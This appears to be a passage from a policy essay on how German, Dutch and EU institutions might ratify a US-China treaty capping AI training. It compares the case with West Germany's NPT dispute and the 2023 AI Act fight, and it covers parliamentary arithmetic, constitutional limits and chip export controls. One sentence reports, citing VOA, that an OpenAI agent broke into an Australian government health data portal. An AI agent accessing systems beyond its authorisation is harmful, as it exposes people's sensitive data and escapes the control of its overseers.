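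A proposal by eva b on the forum LessWrong reverses the roles by having middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. They would do this because they have little control over how carefully a superpower handles the danger. Allied governments would write this agreement themselves, which would remove the complaint that others had dictated it. But they would have to confront Washington, a prospect that frightened many Christian Democrats in 1967 more than the NPT did.

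### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are far from agreeing to any such limit. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In Washington that September, they added a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents count.

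The United States and China do not even fully agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both leaders had accepted Trump's term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

In a speech on 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's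 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But it applies only to military use and does not restrict which models companies can train.

No allied government or large European AI company appears to have complained publicly that the two powers were making a deal without consulting it. This is weak evidence of how they would react to a cap on training, because the dialogue requires nothing of them. In 1966 and 1967, by contrast, Bonn resented treaty language that closed off a specific German option.

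Allies have a stake in the talks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says Australia has reported that an AI agent from the American company OpenAI broke into a government health data portal, yet the new channel connects only Washington and Beijing. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, its foreign ministry said in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Countries that felt left out could cite that position against an agreement run by two powers, even one that China had helped to write.

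So far, third countries have felt the rivalry more than the cooperation. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using data centres there. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

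### The path through Germany

If the United States and China adopted MIRI's draft and asked Germany to join, the cabinet could sign on its own authority, as Brandt's did in 1969. But ratification would need a consent law under Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, because the agreement would regulate political relations and require new federal legislation. As with the NPT, the Bundestag could accept or reject the text but could not rewrite it.

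The European Union would complicate ratification, much as Euratom did. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the Union may conclude an agreement that could affect its common rules, and its AI Act already sets such rules for large models. National security remains the member states' responsibility, so authority over the agreement would probably be split between the Union and its members. The Union's part would need a qualified majority of governments and most likely the European Parliament's consent, while the members' part would need ratification in all 27 states.

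The EU's trade agreement with Canada shows how slow approval can be. The Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signature in October 2016, and the Bundestag approved the agreement only in December 2022. The EU could apply much of it provisionally in the meantime, but a provisional ban on AI training would be much harder to defend. MIRI's draft is also open only to states, so either the two powers would have to add a clause for the EU, or the EU would have to authorise its members to join on its behalf.

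A German government that wanted the agreement could probably get it through the Bundestag. Chancellor Merz's coalition of the CDU/CSU and the SPD won 328 of the 630 seats in the February 2025 election, and a majority is 316. No party appears to have said how it would vote on an international cap on AI training, so the table gives related positions.

| Party | Seats won in 2025 | Related position |
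|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 208 (44 of them CSU) | More computing capacity in Germany, lighter AI rules for business |
| AfD | 152 | Less regulation from Brussels, no transfer of powers to international bodies |
| SPD | 120 | Same coalition programme as the CDU/CSU, with more emphasis on workers' rights |
| Greens | 85 | Support for the AI Act, though they helped to soften it when in government |
| Left | 64 | Stricter public control of technology companies |
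| SSW | 1 | No prominent position |

The CSU's votes matter more to the governing majority than they did under Kiesinger. Without them, the CDU and SPD would have 284 votes, 32 short of a majority. The Greens could make up the difference, so the CSU could not block the consent law alone, but it could again threaten to leave the government or its joint group with the CDU. The far-right AfD, the largest opposition party, would be the most likely to fight the agreement on principle. It opposed the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement as a loss of national sovereignty, and a council consisting of the United States and China would be easier to attack on those grounds.

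The Federal Constitutional Court could be a greater obstacle than the parties. It has ruled that the government may not develop a treaty beyond what the Bundestag approved in the consent law. MIRI's draft would let two foreign governments amend the agreement without asking the German government, so the Bundestag would be consenting to duties it could not foresee. The restrictions on research would also conflict with Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, which guarantees academic freedom. The state can limit that freedom only to protect other constitutional values, such as human life. The court would therefore have to assess the danger, and it might find the restrictions justified if it accepted MIRI's view.

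A lawsuit alone could delay ratification by years. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down Germany's law approving the treaty for a European patent court, after a single lawyer complained that the Bundestag had passed the law without a two-thirds majority. The court required that majority because the patent court was closely tied to the European Union. The treaty took effect only in 2023. An AI agreement led by the United States and China would more likely come under Article 24 of the Basic Law, which allows the Federation to transfer powers to international organisations by ordinary law, without a two-thirds majority.

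If the judges decided otherwise, ratification would need two-thirds of the Bundestag, or 420 votes. The CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens together won 413 seats, so the government would also need votes from the Left or the AfD, and those two parties together could block ratification. No opposition party could block the NPT in 1974.

### The Dutch and their machines

The Netherlands could cause Washington and Beijing more difficulty than Germany could, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. MIRI's draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of the equipment that makes them. Each equipment sale would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, so China could stop ASML from supplying an American factory. The draft also restricts research into better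 ways to make AI chips, which is much of what ASML's engineers do, and lets the council cap chip production. These rules would also affect the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf, which make the optics and lasers for ASML's machines.

The Dutch constitution requires both chambers of parliament to approve a treaty. A recent dispute over the EU's association agreement with Ukraine shows what opponents might achieve. Both chambers had approved the agreement, but 61 per cent of Dutch voters rejected it in an advisory referendum in April 2016. The other governments refused to reopen the text. In December the governments adopted a decision stating that the agreement did not promise Ukraine membership or military support, and the Netherlands ratified it in June 2017. The opponents had delayed ratification by about a year and obtained a statement about the treaty's meaning, much like the CDU/CSU critics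 of the NPT, although this statement came from all the governments involved.

The United States has also persuaded the Netherlands to restrict exports without a treaty. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to a Chinese customer, but under American pressure it let the licence lapse in 2019, before ASML had shipped the machine. In 2023, again under American pressure, it began to restrict some older machines. It used its ordinary licensing powers both times, so parliament did not have to ratify anything. Two superpowers that wanted allies to hold back chips and machines could start the same way. Allied parliaments would have to approve permanent inspections and criminal penalties on research, but perhaps not the first restrictions.

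### The AI Act dispute of 2023

Allied governments have already fought over limits on large AI models. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, Germany, France and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. The Paris start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules, and one of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs. The three countries had almost half of the EU's population, and with the support of one more government they could have blocked the law.

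The resistance lasted a few weeks. On 8 December negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that carry "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The three governments did get lighter duties for many open-source models and a code of practice that developers could follow to comply. Volker Wissing, Germany's liberal digital minister, gave up his opposition at the end of January 2024, and all 27 governments approved the text a few days later. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed the code.

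As in the NPT dispute, the objectors changed some terms and then accepted the agreement. But this time the resistance came from ministries that wanted to protect national companies, not from parliaments. The European Parliament had insisted on binding rules and passed the final law by 523 votes to 46. The Greens ran the German economics ministry at the time, so a party's general support for regulation did not predict what its ministers would do when rules threatened a German company's interests.

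The AI Act is also a mild test, because it regulates how companies develop large models, whereas MIRI's draft would forbid them to train new ones starting at a tenth of the size that triggers the Act's stricter duties. Proposed international agreements generally set lower thresholds than existing laws, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Mistral could adapt to the Act but could not keep training its leading models under MIRI's limit, so it would resist much more strongly, and the French government probably would too.

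### How far the nuclear comparison goes

An AI restraint agreement would probably revive the complaint about two classes of states. The NPT let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. MIRI's draft applies the same training limit to all members, including the United States and China, but critics could still object that these two powers would run the agreement and approve everyone else's training runs. Adenauer's complaint about becoming an "inspected object" would fit this arrangement better than it fitted the NPT, where an international agency did the inspecting. Companies could also keep using the models they had already trained, which would preserve the American and Chinese lead.

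Vague terms would cause trouble again. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition. For training, Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by treating any unauthorised run above the numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. For research, the draft has no such limits and restricts whatever would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Unlike the NPT, the draft appoints a technical body to interpret its terms, and either superpower can veto that body's decisions. An ally would get a clear answer from this body but might not trust it.

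Industry would have better grounds for its fears than in 1967, because an AI agreement like MIRI's draft would end a line of business, whereas the NPT let West German reactors keep running. But the draft would also normally deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement. That would press an ally that makes few advanced chips to join, much as West Germany's need for American uranium helped the supporters of ratification in 1974.

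The comparison fails most clearly on the effects of delay. West Germany had renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954 and was not building any, so its 82 months outside the NPT did little immediate harm. No ally has made a similar promise about AI, and private companies could keep training models while parliament debated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, the year of delay that the CDU/CSU caused would let a company reach the same ability with a third of the computing. Over 82 months, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 1,800. The draft agreement would ban the research behind this progress, but only in countries that had joined.

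Public opinion may favour an AI agreement more than it favoured the NPT, which few West Germans were enthusiastic about. Finke considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, where surveys exist, but notes that there is little data for most countries. Support in surveys may also be shallow, and Strauss was able to delay the cabinet over the NPT even though few West Germans shared his anger at it.

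### The superpowers' own politics

Allied parliaments would matter only after the United States and China had agreed on a text, and there is little sign that they will. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports more of Trump's speech, in which he admitted that AI had some dangers but said he would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it.

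Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States leads in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, and that this competition complicates any talks on cooperation. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They hope leaders will change their minds once they understand the danger, and a serious accident might have that effect.

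Even the present talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump has two years left in office, and divisions within his administration are driving the latest restrictions on chip exports, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China has threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and that the Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections.

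Approving a treaty is also harder in the United States than under Germany's ordinary rules, because it needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The NPT passed easily in 1969, but in 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty that President Clinton had signed in 1996. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as Obama did with the Paris climate agreement, but a successor can leave it just as easily, as Trump did. A German or Dutch member of parliament might reasonably hesitate to give up the country's largest computers in return for an American promise that could end with the next election.
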